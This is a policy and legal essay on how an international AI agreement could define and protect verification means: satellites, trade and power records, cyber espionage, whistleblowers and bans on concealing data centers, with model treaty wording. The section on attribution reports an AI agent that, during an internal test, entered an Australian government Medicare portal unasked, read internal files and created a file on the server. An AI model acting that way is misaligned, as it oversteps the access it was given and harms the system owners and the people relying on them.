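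### Power and trade records

Electricity records can reveal a building that uses a large, steady amount of power day and night, but they do not prove that it houses AI. Smelters and chip factories have similar loads, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. An owner can also stay out of the records by generating power on site.

Trade data are more useful for tracing chips to companies than to buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalog of large sites covered only 15% of the total. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That many chips would be enough for several very large hidden clusters.

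A promise not to interfere doesn't suit either kind of record, because the host's own utilities and customs offices produce the data and could stop publishing the figures or falsify them. The agreement could require the parties to supply specified records and forbid them to make false entries. Without a duty to supply records, a government could classify its electricity statistics after signing, arguably without breaching the agreement.

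### What the international-law qualifier settled

Article XII protected only collection "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". For satellites, this phrase settled a dispute over whether reconnaissance from orbit was lawful. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had opened space to all states and barred them from claiming any of it, but it did not mention reconnaissance. When Moscow and Washington promised in 1972 not to interfere with each other's NTM, they accepted in effect that photographing a country from orbit was lawful, since otherwise the promise would have protected almost nothing. China has joined the Outer Space Treaty and flies its own reconnaissance satellites, so it would find it awkward to argue that they are unlawful.

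The phrase is much less clear about aircraft that stay outside national airspace. The United States claims a right to fly surveillance missions up to 12 nautical miles from another country's coast, while China objects to such flights within its exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. In 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided about 70 miles from Hainan. If China jammed such a plane while an Article XII clause was in force, the two governments would first have to argue about the law of the sea. Stating a distance in the agreement would avoid that argument.

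The qualifier also gives the accused party a defense. A government caught jamming can argue that the collection was unlawful and therefore unprotected, using whichever reading of the law suits it. The wording does not specify whether the law is that in force at signature or at the time of collection, which matters where the rules are still developing, as they are for hacking. Drafters can keep the familiar phrase and add a sentence declaring that collection from outer space satisfies it, which removes the defense in the cases that matter most for data centers.

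### Three ways to define the protected means

The open phrase of 1972 could cover new sensors without a treaty amendment, as it did when the United States flew its first operational radar imaging satellite in the late 1980s. But an open phrase also covers sensors that the parties never considered. If someone learns to infer from orbit what a cluster is computing, perhaps from small changes in its heat, the host will already have promised not to interfere. Soviet negotiators could accept this risk when the secret was the number of silos, but a government may be less willing to accept it when its companies' most valuable secrets are inside the buildings.

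With a closed list, the host knows exactly what it is accepting. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which let its members fly over one another's territory, used one, allowing four categories of sensor and limiting the detail each could record. Its rules were written for film, and the members did not bring in digital cameras until the 2010s. That delay was tolerable because the planes flew with the host's permission and carried equipment the host could examine. A similar delay would be worse for satellites, because a new sensor would stay unprotected until every party agreed to add it, and a party with something to hide would have a reason to refuse.

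MIRI's draft treaty defines NTM with an open list, though it looks like a closed one. The definition in Article II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Scher and colleagues repeat in the paper version, is that NTM "includes" satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery and other remote-sensing capabilities. The words "includes" and "other" leave room for capabilities that the list doesn't name. The definition then limits NTM to capabilities used for verification "consistent with" the agreement, so the reader has to go back to the article that uses the term. A host could accept this text believing it had agreed only to satellites and find that it had also agreed to hacking, at least where the international-law qualifier did not rule that out.

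An open phrase with exclusions avoids most of these problems, provided that the exclusions describe where and how the collection takes place. Sensors change every few years, but a state's border and the difference between photographing a building and breaking into its computers do not. A clause might read:

> National technical means are systems that a Party operates or obtains data from, and that collect information about another Party from outer space or anywhere else outside that other Party's territory, territorial sea and airspace. They include optical, thermal and radar satellites. They do not include access to computers, networks or cables without consent, or the use of human agents. This definition does not affect the lawfulness of any collection it does not cover.

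The reference to cables is necessary because a tap on an undersea cable would otherwise pass the geographical test. The last sentence lets both governments sign without conceding anything about espionage they may already be doing. This method can still go wrong if a new sensor proves far more intrusive than expected, so the parties should review the exclusions every few years and keep the existing text in force until they agree on a change. They could also replace the term "national technical means", which Scher and colleagues note some governments may no longer use officially.

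### Acts that count as interference

General international law gives satellite operators little protection against interference. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania points out that interfering with a satellite does not clearly violate the UN Charter. Now that New START has ended, no arms control treaty in force protects the monitoring of data centers either, so an AI agreement would have to include its own rule against interference.

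American officials understood the New START clause to forbid destroying, blinding, jamming or otherwise interfering with the other side's NTM. A new text should name these acts and keep "otherwise interfere" to cover acts the drafters did not foresee. It should also separate interference from concealment. Interference acts on the collecting system, such as by aiming a laser at a camera, while concealment changes the object being observed. A fake cooling tower on a roof would fall under the anti-concealment clause, if either clause covers it.

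Jamming uses radio noise to drown out a satellite's radar or its link to the ground. Dazzling overwhelms a camera with laser light for a few seconds, and a stronger beam can damage the camera permanently. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law reports that analysts have identified five Chinese laser-dazzling bases in Xinjiang. Owning such a base would not breach a non-interference clause, and scientific stations also point lasers at satellites to measure their distance. The clause should therefore ban any beam that degrades a protected sensor, whatever its stated purpose.

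False signals are harder to notice. An attacker can send a radar satellite fake echoes, or send commands that the satellite accepts as its owner's. The Center also states that Chinese hackers took control of a civilian imaging satellite in 2008. A US congressional commission gave a more cautious account in 2011, saying that the intruders had gained the ability to command a NASA satellite but sent no commands. The commission did not establish who they were. A clause that forbids only "disrupting" a satellite might not cover such an intrusion, so it should also ban gaining unauthorized control.

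The ban should cover attacks, including hacking, on the receiving stations and data links that satellites need to get their pictures to the ground. It should apply wherever the stations are, because states often place them in other countries. Drafters who also want to ban anti-satellite tests that scatter debris should do so explicitly. *An Inference about Interference* (Koplow, 2014) argues that the existing clauses already prohibit these tests, because the fragments will eventually interfere with an NTM satellite, but governments have not acted as if they believed this. When Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in 2021, while New START was in force, the main American complaint was about the danger to astronauts and other spacecraft.

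The last act on the list is restricting access to satellite images, which a government can do without an attack. It can order its imaging companies to withhold pictures of particular places, or it can buy up the pictures. In 2001 the US government bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's images of Afghanistan, so it didn't need to issue an order. An AI agreement could forbid a party to restrict the sale of images of sites relevant to compliance, whether by order or by exclusive purchase. Governments will insist on an exception for military operations, and it should have a time limit. This promise matters more to independent researchers and states without their own satellites than it does between the United States and China, which have their own.

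Drafters also have to decide whether interference must be deliberate to count as a breach. Article XII uses the word "deliberate" for concealment but not for interference, so on a strict reading accidental interference would be a breach. In 1975 American early-warning satellites registered intense infrared light from the Soviet Union. Press reports suggested that Soviet lasers were responsible, but the US government concluded that the source was burning gas pipelines. A sensible rule would require a party to stop any interference once notified, and would treat the interference as a violation if it was deliberate or continued after the notice.

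### The jamming allegation of 1984

The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*, a short memorandum dated June 8, 1984, publicly accused the Soviet Union of jamming the American satellites that monitored missile tests. It claims that the jamming began after the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in September 1983. According to the intelligence experts it cites, the jamming was electronically precise and coincided with test flights, which would make an accident unlikely.

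The public evidence is thin and does not prove the charge. Heritage is a conservative advocacy group, and it used the jamming in its memorandum to argue for testing an American anti-satellite weapon. The memorandum relies on stories in the *Washington Times* and *Defense Daily* from earlier that week and on confirmation from unnamed officials. No government finding appears to be public. In January 1984, several months after the jamming supposedly began, President Reagan sent Congress a list of seven Soviet violations that included encrypted telemetry but not jamming. The officials may still have been right and had reasons to keep the details secret.

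The memorandum also classifies the encryption of telemetry as interference with NTM. This stretches the word, since a missile that encrypts its own transmissions does nothing to the satellite that receives them. The treaty did not define interference, so an accuser could combine a weak charge of jamming with a much better documented complaint about encryption. A list of the acts that count as interference would have made it easier to judge each charge on its own evidence.

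### Whether private satellites need express protection

When negotiators wrote the earlier clauses, only governments had satellites good enough to count missile silos. The first commercial satellite with roughly one-meter resolution was launched in 1999. Companies such as Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor now sell images for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Koplow (2024) warns that the new reliance on commercial satellites for military and intelligence work undermines long-standing legal foundations.

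The old wording leaves unclear whether commercial satellites are covered. Images that a government buys are arguably among the means "at its disposal", but a company's satellite is not obviously a *national* means, particularly if the company is foreign. International radio rules protect commercial satellites from harmful interference, but they largely exempt military transmitters, which are the most likely source of jamming. A state accused of dazzling a private satellite could therefore argue that no promise covered it.

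Commercial satellites are worth protecting because governments can show their pictures to anyone. A state that detects a suspicious site with a secret satellite may hesitate to publish the image, since doing so would reveal how good the camera is. It can publish a commercial image without revealing its own capabilities, and outside analysts can buy their own copy and check the claim.

The parties could exchange lists of the commercial satellites whose images they buy and promise not to interfere with them in peacetime. Protecting a private satellite only while it is collecting for the agreement would not work, because the same satellite may photograph a data center, a wheat field and a naval base within minutes, and the host cannot tell which customer ordered which picture. In a war, a satellite that helps one side find targets may become a lawful target itself, and an AI agreement is unlikely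 to change that.

The lists should also include companies from countries outside the agreement. Airbus is European and SatVu is British, so a clause limited to American and Chinese firms would leave some of the most useful sensors unprotected, including HotSat-2. The United States or China could promise not to interfere with these satellites even if no European government had joined the agreement.

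## Cyber intrusion and espionage as verification

Both versions of MIRI's draft treaty list "cyber" capabilities among the national technical means (NTM) that parties may not obstruct. Scher and colleagues do not explain the term. Their commentary on Article X describes NTM as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing, and the precedents they cite are treaties on missiles, missile defenses and nuclear tests. They may have meant to protect intrusion into a rival's computers, or only to make the list complete. A government reading the draft would have to assume the broader meaning, because only the definition would bind it.

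Cyber espionage could give a state access to a site's job schedules, activity logs and internal messages, which could reveal what its chips are computing. Satellites cannot show this. Baker and colleagues include cyber intelligence, along with human and signals intelligence, among the ways a state could look for violations. However, this access is unreliable because the operator may end it by accident with a software update, and a careful violator can keep the training cluster off outside networks.

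### The law of peacetime espionage

No treaty prohibits spying in general. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), by a former CIA officer, points out that espionage is a crime in nearly every country. Many of the governments that outlaw it also run agencies that spy on other states. Governments disagree about how sovereignty applies to networks, which mainly determines whether entering another state's computers also violates international law.

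The most detailed legal guide is the second *Tallinn Manual*, which a group of legal experts wrote for a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center in Estonia. It is not binding, although more than fifty states commented on drafts. Jensen (2018), one of the experts, summarizes it in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*. Under Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage by a state does not in itself violate international law, but the way it is carried out might. Most of the experts thought that copying data remotely broke no rule, while a few believed that a severe enough theft could. If an agent did the work while physically present in the target country, most considered it a breach of that country's sovereignty, while the others regarded espionage as an exception.

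States also disagree about when cyber operations are unlawful. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Peacetime cyber espionage* reproduces two American statements. In 2020 the Defense Department's general counsel found too little consistent state practice to conclude that customary international law generally prohibits cyber operations short of force or coercive intervention. In 2021 the United States added that remote operations on another state's computers are not unlawful in themselves, but conceded that some could be. France takes a much stricter view and treats any unauthorized penetration of its systems by a state as a breach of sovereignty. Iran has argued that unlawful intrusion into public or private networks may breach sovereignty, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 01*. China emphasizes sovereignty over its networks in its diplomacy, so it is unlikely to endorse the American position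 in a treaty, regardless of what its own agencies do.

More governments now publish their views. By early 2026, 17 NATO members had issued national positions and ten more were covered only by a common European Union declaration, according to ComplexDiscovery. But an AI agreement depends first on the United States and China, and drafters cannot wait for those two countries' views to converge.

This disagreement makes the ABM Treaty's international-law qualifier, which MIRI's draft repeats, a poor fit for cyber collection. Washington could argue that remote hacking satisfies the qualifier, and Beijing could dispute that. Listing "cyber" in the definition strengthens Washington's argument, since the parties must have meant the word to cover something. Washington could also claim that Beijing consented by signing. This is a serious legal point because a state's consent makes lawful an act that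 would otherwise breach its sovereignty.

Commercial secrets complicate matters further. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, the prevailing opinion is that customary law does not prohibit economic cyber espionage. In September 2015, however, Presidents Obama and Xi said that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. An intelligence service caught with a company's model weights could claim it was checking compliance with the AI agreement, which would make the 2015 understanding even harder to enforce.

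### Why observation looks like sabotage

Unlike a satellite taking photographs, an intruder inside a cluster's control system can often damage what it observes. Reading the job schedule requires access to the machine that holds it, and that access may also let the intruder copy the weights, corrupt a training run or shut the site down later. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, describe the same problem in data centers where several companies rent space and one tenant might use its physical access to spy on, steal from or disrupt another. They estimate that such shared sites hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. An intrusion meant to check one tenant's compliance could therefore reach the machines of another tenant, perhaps one from a country outside the agreement.

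An operator who detects an intrusion usually has to guess its purpose, and will probably assume the worst. Two terabytes of weights would take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so they may be gone before the operator learns what the intruder wants. MIRI's draft would give hosts another reason for alarm, because it allows parties to sabotage a project heading for superintelligence. A foreign program in a national laboratory's cluster could be a monitoring tool or the beginning of an attack.

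The European think tank interface observes in *cyber red flags* that affected states may largely accept political cyber espionage in peacetime, but not operations that disrupt or coerce. That tolerance is fragile when a state that discovers an intrusion cannot tell which kind it is.

The danger exists already, as supporters of cyber NTM could point out, because intelligence services will try to enter each other's AI companies with or without a treaty. But today a host that finds an intruder can expel it, prosecute anyone it catches and protest, all without having to justify itself. If a treaty protected the intrusion, the host would have to justify defending itself. A promise to look without altering anything would help only if the host could check that it was kept, which the host usually could not do.

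Intrusion can also make the evidence it produces less credible. Someone who can change files on a server could have planted the incriminating log, and the accused government will say so. The accuser can rebut this only by explaining how it got the log, and it would probably lose its access as a result.

### Patching as interference

Operators constantly install patches, updates that repair flaws in software. If an agreement protects cyber collection as a means of verification, patching a flaw that a foreign intelligence service was using obstructs protected monitoring. Under the ABM Treaty's wording, which arguably covers even accidental interference, a country could be in breach because a technician at a cloud company installed a routine update without suspecting an intrusion.

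Distinguishing interference from concealment does not solve this problem. Deleting a foreign intelligence service's program from a cluster would be interference, while repairing the flaw that let it in looks more like concealment. A security team would normally do both at once, without knowing whether the intruder was a treaty partner or a criminal. It could not find out by asking, because no intelligence service is likely to identify its own program.

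Without an exemption for ordinary security work, a ban on interfering with cyber espionage would require companies to leave known flaws open, and criminals and other governments could use those flaws to reach the model weights. An exemption would solve this problem but remove most of the ban's protection, because the host could repair every flaw and expel every intruder. It is hard to see wording that avoids both results, because the collecting program runs on the host's own machines.

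### Finding out who broke in

On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending in an internal test and had not asked it to break in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. On September 10 the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. The agency's staff learned of the intrusion from this email, which they noticed the next afternoon, twelve weeks after the agent had entered the portal.

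Even then it was unclear what had happened. OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server, but that there was no evidence of access to patient records. On September 25, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the site's archived code had directed visitors to an entry point that required no login, so the agent may not have needed to bypass any access controls. Neither side had released the activity logs. Services Australia had confirmed by then that the portal had a vulnerability, but this is consistent with either a break-in or a badly configured website.

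Suppose the portal had been a Chinese training cluster during a dispute over compliance. Its operator would have found an American program that had read internal files and written a file of its own. The operator could not easily have told whether the program was a stray test agent or part of an intelligence operation, and the US government would have denied responsibility in either case. *Hostile acts without intent*, the title of the Lowy Institute's commentary on the Australian case, describes a possibility that the older law of espionage hardly had to consider.

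The legal tests for attribution are demanding. As Jensen explains, a state is responsible for its own agencies even when they exceed their authority. It is responsible for private actors only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts their conduct as its own. Even supplying the tools and choosing the targets may not amount to "effective control". The *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed that tracing an operation to government computers is usually not enough to show that the government was behind it, since intruders can take over or imitate other people's systems. Under these tests, the United States would not be responsible for an accident like the one in Australia. A victim that retaliated against the United States might itself be acting unlawfully, because international law permits countermeasures only against a responsible state.

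An AI agreement could reduce this danger without solving attribution. Each party could agree to report any intrusion into another party's data centers by an AI system operating from its territory, within a few days of learning about it, and to make the operator preserve the logs. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, argues that OpenAI was responsible for telling the Australian government once it found out about the intrusion. A reporting duty would have shortened the month that OpenAI took to do so, but not the 54 days that, by Stone's count, passed before OpenAI noticed the intrusion.

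### Four ways to write the clause

Drafters can protect cyber collection, leave it unmentioned, exclude it, or exclude it and give the other side an agreed supply of data instead.

| Option | Legality | Risk of escalation | Verification value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect cyber collection | Lawful between the parties if they clearly consent; third countries' machines remain a problem | High | Potentially high, but a patch can end it |
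| Stay silent | Disputed, as it is now | Moderate | Whatever covert spying yields |
| Exclude it expressly | Existing law stays as it is | Lower | The same covert spying, without treaty protection |
| Exclude it and add a data channel | Clear, because the host agrees to the transfers | Lowest | Good at declared sites once the equipment is reliable; none at hidden ones |

Protecting cyber intrusion for verification offers the most in theory. It would suit two governments that trusted each other to observe systems without tampering with them, but such governments would hardly need it. A party would also have to explain to its companies, and possibly its courts, why a foreign intelligence service may carry out intrusions that domestic law punishes.

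The traditional solution is to leave espionage out of the treaty text, which spares negotiators from having to discuss it. This worked for satellites because the two superpowers came to share an understanding of what "national technical means" covered. The United States and China have no such understanding about hacking. If the text uses only that phrase, each side can adopt the interpretation that suits it when a dispute begins, and a government that has just lost access to a rival's network could even complain of interference. Leaving espionage unmentioned is still better than using MIRI's single word, which makes that complaint easier.

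An express exclusion prevents the complaint. It does not have to condemn espionage or require either government to stop, and both can keep their existing views of sovereignty. A complete ban on cyber intrusion would be very hard to enforce when a victim cannot prove who broke in, and neither government would be likely to obey it. A narrower ban on tampering with the agreement's monitoring equipment is more realistic, because both sides would depend on that equipment and have a reason to keep it trustworthy.

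Exclusion alone does not verify how the chips are used. The host could fill part of this gap by sending agreed information about chip use through a data channel. Scher and colleagues mention START I as a possible model. Its parties shared almost all the telemetry from their missile tests, along with any playback equipment and formatting information needed to read it. They also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which receives encrypted data from more than 1,400 cameras and about 400 radiation and other sensors worldwide. The channel should carry data only outward, so it does not become another way into the cluster.

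Such a channel is not ready for use everywhere. Scher and colleagues believe that current remote monitoring technology probably has security flaws that would let chip owners bypass it. Until better equipment exists, they expect that either inspectors would have to stay on site continuously or the owner would have to switch the chips off. The channel would also not expose undeclared clusters. To find those, the parties would still depend on satellites, informants and ordinary intelligence work.

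The fourth option is nonetheless the best of the group, and its two parts need not start together. The exclusion can apply from the day the agreement enters into force, with the data channel following site by site as the equipment passes its tests. The text might read:

> Nothing in this Agreement authorizes a Party to enter another Party's computers or networks without consent. Repairing or securing a computer system, or removing an intruder from it, is not interference with national technical means. No Party may alter, disable or falsify the monitoring equipment or data provided for in this Agreement.

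The second sentence covers only interference. The anti-concealment clause has to specify whether a security measure might still amount to concealment.

### Human sources and whistleblowers

People can report activity that satellites and hackers can't detect, such as a training run inside a military facility with no outside connection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers AI research harder to detect than the secret weapons programs of the past, because it may need relatively few chips and has no other conspicuous physical input. The paper proposes traditional intelligence work on high-risk organizations, and secure reporting channels for people who know of secret projects.

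An agreement should treat recruited spies and whistleblowers differently even when they hand over the same document. A government is unlikely to promise immunity to citizens whom a foreign service has recruited, but it might agree to protect an employee who reports a violation to a joint body it helped create. Neither kind of source belongs in the definition of NTM, since a promise not to "interfere" with human sources would make it unclear whether ordinary counterintelligence was still allowed.

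Article X of MIRI's draft protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who in good faith provide credible information about a violation, as well as relatives and close associates at risk. Parties must prevent dismissal, prosecution, threats and other retaliation, and a nondisclosure agreement cannot block a report. Parties must also offer asylum and help with safe travel. Mistreating a whistleblower also violates the agreement. Scher and colleagues considered adding financial rewards but warn that these may look like paying citizens to defect.

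The case for such a program is fairly strong. Scher and Thiergart estimate that states could set one up in less than a year. Mulligan writes that many potential sources are conflicted about their AI work, partly because of the dangers it may pose. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers on their technical staff, so a large secret project would probably have to recruit from a small profession in which people know one another. A few researchers working with ordinary hardware would be much less likely to include an informant.

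Mulligan warns that AI makes it easier to invent plausible intelligence and support it with fabricated photographs and documents. An intelligence tip should therefore be enough to prompt questions or an inspection, but not to establish a violation.

Interviews with researchers could help test what informants report. MIRI's draft allows a researcher's home state to oversee the interview, supposedly to prevent misconduct, but few researchers would accuse their government with one of its officials in the room. Scher and Thiergart's proposal to hold interviews on neutral ground, with guarantees of safety, is more promising. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed scope, which should make it easier for the host to let its researchers attend.

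MIRI's whistleblower article has a more serious weakness. It protects people who report to the coalition "or a Party", so an engineer who took evidence directly to a rival's intelligence service would qualify, and the home government could not prosecute. Both Washington and Beijing would probably reject this. Drafters could protect only reports to the agreement's technical body, but whistleblowers would have reason to distrust it. The draft requires that body to keep their identities confidential, but also to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden Chinese cluster, the report might go to Beijing, including details that only a few colleagues could have known. The unfiltered sharing rule needs an exception that keeps such a report from the accused government at least until the whistleblower and any family at risk are safe.

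## Defining a forbidden act of concealment

A satellite or an informant may reveal that a host has covered part of a site, but whether the cover breaches an agreement depends on how that agreement defines concealment. The SALT agreements defined it in one sentence. A party violated the ban only if it deliberately took a measure that impeded the use of national technical means (NTM) to verify compliance with the agreement.

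### The elements of the SALT clause

A measure is something a party does, so a party has not taken one if cloud or forest happens to hide a construction site, or if it fails to mention a new site. The clause also binds only the "Party", meaning the state. This was enough when the state owned every missile, but companies own most large data centers, and a government could argue that a screen put up by a company was not its own act. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues leaves this gap open. Article IV forbids each party to permit prohibited training runs by anyone in its jurisdiction, but the concealment clause in Article X covers only measures that the party itself uses.

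The word "deliberate" excludes accidents, but in 1972 it was ambiguous. On a broad reading, it covers almost any roof, because someone decided to build it. On a narrower reading, the builder must also have wanted to hide something from the other side. The accuser then has to prove a motive, and intelligence services often will not reveal the best evidence of it, such as an intercepted call.

A measure impedes verification if it makes verification harder, even if not impossible. To prove that a measure has done so, the accuser has to explain what its satellites could see before and cannot see now, which reveals the satellites' capabilities to the host. The host can reply that the accuser has other sensors that still work.

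The article refers to NTM, so it covers only concealment from NTM. A host that lies to inspectors or destroys purchase records may breach other articles, but not this one. Finally, the hidden object must be relevant to compliance. The accuser must therefore connect an object it cannot see to a treaty limit, and would probably have to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a new substation next to the covered building.

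### What SALT II added

SALT II repeated the clause in Article XV and added interpretive texts, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces beneath the article in *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979). Carter and Brezhnev signed these texts, so they carried more weight than the unilateral 1972 American statement on covered shipyards.

The First Agreed Statement settled the ambiguity about motive by defining deliberate concealment measures as those "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification". A roof built to keep off snow was therefore lawful even if it blocked a satellite's view. The definition made the clause clearer but harder to enforce, because the accuser now plainly had to prove purpose as well as effect. Article XV still prohibited only measures "which impede verification", so a failed attempt at concealment was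 arguably not a breach.

Article XVII provided for innocent obstruction by assigning the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) to consider "unintended impeding of verification". A government could bring up the roof there without accusing anyone of cheating, although the treaty did not oblige the host to remove it.

The First Common Understanding made the clause stricter by applying the duty to every provision of the treaty, including those on testing. It specifically covered measures that hid the association between intercontinental missiles and their launchers during a test. This mattered because SALT II counted launchers by type. Once a party had developed and tested a launcher for intercontinental missiles, nearly all launchers of that type counted toward its limit. A party that could hide which launcher had fired a missile might keep an entire type out of the count.

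Data centers go through a comparable stage during construction, when satellites can see the foundations, frame and layout that a roof will later cover. A host might argue that it can screen an unfinished site because the agreement's limits apply only to working clusters. An AI clause should therefore state that the duty not to conceal applies from the start of construction.

The Second Agreed Statement made an exception for testing penetration aids, devices such as decoys that help a warhead get past missile defenses. These devices can also confuse radars monitoring compliance, so without the exception each side could have called the other's tests concealment. The weight of penetration aids still counted toward a missile's throw-weight, the total load it could deliver. Negotiators can thus protect one military practice by name without weakening the general rule. The remaining understandings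 covered telemetry encryption and shelters over missile silos.

START I dropped the requirement that concealment be deliberate. Its Article IX (text at FAS) bans "concealment measures that impede verification" without the word "deliberate", and the US government's legal analysis of the treaty, also at FAS, does not explain the omission. Without that word, an innocent cover could be a breach, so the negotiators exempted cover and concealment practices at missile bases and deployment areas, as well as shelters that protect weapons from the weather.

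### Three tests and four cases

These treaties suggest three ways to define concealment for AI facilities. An intent test depends on why the host built a screen, while an effect test depends on whether the screen blocks observation. A list test bans specific acts regardless of intent or effect, such as disguising a data center as another building, masking its heat, or falsifying power and ownership records.

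START I listed four prohibited ways of denying access to missile test data. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility of a similar rule for locations, prohibiting data centers on submarines or in bunkers. MIRI's draft comes closest to a list in its whistleblower article. The version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* protects people who report concealed chips, undeclared data centers or falsified declarations, but its concealment clause does not name any acts.

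The table applies the three tests, with the list limited to the acts named above, to cases that an AI agreement would probably face.

| Case | Intent test | Effect test | List test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof over cooling equipment | Breach only if the owner wanted to hide the equipment | Breach if analysts can no longer estimate the site's size | Probably no breach if the heat still escapes |
| Data center inside a military base | Usually no breach | No breach, since satellites can see the building | No breach |
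| Shell company that owns the site | Breach if the aim is to mislead other parties | No breach, since the view is the same | Breach only if the records are false |
| Decoy data center | Breach if aimed at monitoring, doubtful if aimed at wartime attackers | Unclear, since it blocks no view | No breach unless the list includes decoys |

The tests' results differ most for the roof. It hides the fans and cooling units that analysts count to estimate power use, but the owner can justify it by citing snow, hail or noise complaints. Engineering evidence may help test that explanation, because a solid roof over air-cooled equipment traps hot air and makes cooling less efficient. Timing is also relevant if the owner builds the roof shortly after another party has asked about the site.

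START I offers a way to avoid arguing about motive. Under Article XII (text at FAS), each party could request up to seven open displays of missile launchers or bombers a year. The other party had to begin the display within 12 hours and open the roofs of any shelters holding road-mobile launchers. An AI agreement could similarly let a data center's owner keep a roof if the host country agreed to show what was under it on request.

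The military base is more troubling because it tends not to count as concealment under any of the three tests. A fence and armed guards keep out journalists and local officials, but they do not block a satellite's view. The base may already have a large power supply, which would make the new load harder to notice, and the host can say that it chose the location for security. A concealment clause is therefore unsuitable here, and a duty to declare the site works better, provided that it applies to the armed forces. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes no exception for military clusters.

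One weakness of the NTM element is that it does not cover concealment through shell companies. Developers often buy land through subsidiaries with uninformative names, partly to keep sellers from raising the price. Even if a government created such a company purely to mislead its treaty partners, the SALT wording would not apply, because satellite images would still show the same building.

This omission is more serious for small clusters. In their appendix on locating chips, Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful for international verification at every cluster size they would regulate, but give satellites that rating only for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. A false paper trail would therefore damage the evidence that matters most for small clusters. A ban on false ownership records would help, but it would miss a shell company whose registration is accurate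 but discloses little. Requiring declarations to name whoever ultimately controls the site would be a better solution. MIRI's register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, but not their owner.

A decoy adds a false target without hiding the real one. A host might equip an empty hall with fans and heaters so that analysts mistake it for a working data center. This would waste the other parties' time and possibly their inspections. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one party's territory, so 20 convincing decoys could use up the quota. The host might reply that the decoys are there to draw fire in a war, much as penetration aids protect a warhead.

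Earlier treaties sometimes handled lookalikes by requiring visible differences. According to the SALT II text at FAS, the Soviet Union promised that 31 tanker aircraft would have features showing they could not serve as heavy bombers. START I allowed railcars at a closed missile-train garrison only if they differed visibly from launch cars in length, width or height. According to the American analysis at FAS, the treaty did not specify how large the difference had to be. Even so, such a rule lets a party complain about a resemblance without proving why the other side created it.

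### Model wording

No single test handles all four cases well. An intent test covers methods nobody has foreseen, but intent is hard to prove. Effect is easier for the monitoring state to prove, but an effect test can condemn an owner who only wanted to keep snow off the fans. A list of banned methods makes proof simplest, but a careful violator can choose a method not on it. The clause below combines all three tests. It is the author's illustration and does not come from any treaty or published draft.

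> (1) No Party shall take, or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to take, a measure intended to hide anything relevant to compliance with this Agreement from another Party's national technical means, or to misrepresent it to them. This duty applies from the start of a site's construction. (2) No Party shall do or permit any of the following, whatever the purpose: disguise an undeclared data center as another kind of building; build a decoy data center; install equipment that serves only to mask or imitate a data center's heat; or falsify records of a data center's chips, power supply or ownership. (3) If any other measure impedes verification by national technical means, the Party concerned shall, on request, explain it within 14 days and offer an open display or another way to check what the measure covers.

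Like SALT II, Paragraph 1 focuses on a measure's purpose, but it does not require the measure to succeed, so a failed attempt to hide something is still a breach. The word "misrepresent" covers deception that does not block observation. The words "permit anyone in its jurisdiction" extend the duty to companies, as MIRI's draft does for training runs.

An honest operator seldom needs to do what paragraph 2 forbids. The ban on disguise covers only undeclared sites because some city data centers have office-like fronts to satisfy local planners. Such a front deceives nobody once the site is on a register. The rule on heat covers only equipment with no other use because some operators pipe waste heat to nearby homes, which may also make the site look cooler from orbit. The ban on decoys is the most likely to meet resistance because it removes a wartime defense. Parties that insist on keeping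 decoys could exempt a particular kind by name, as SALT II did with penetration aids.

Paragraph 3 applies the effect test without an accusation. It follows SALT II in treating unintended obstruction as a matter for discussion, but adds a duty to respond. The 14-day period is a guess at what is practical. A crew can drive a launcher out of its shelter within START I's 12 hours, but opening up a cooling plant may require engineering work or a shutdown. The parties would also need to cap the number of requests, as START I did, or one of them could use the procedure to study its rival's industry.

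### Why the ban needs a duty to declare sites

This wording alone would not stop a party from building a large data center in the open and saying nothing about it, because neither silence nor a plain hall with its cooling plant in full view is a concealment measure. The host could rely on the difficulty of searching a whole country for one building. If another party did find the site, it would still have to show that someone had tried to hide it to prove a breach of the concealment clause.

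When parties have a duty to declare something, finding it undeclared is itself evidence of a violation. START I listed the places where the parties could keep certain rocket motors for mobile missiles. According to the American analysis at FAS, the presence of even one of these motors anywhere the treaty did not permit would be a violation. The party that found it did not have to prove that anyone had hidden the motor, or why.

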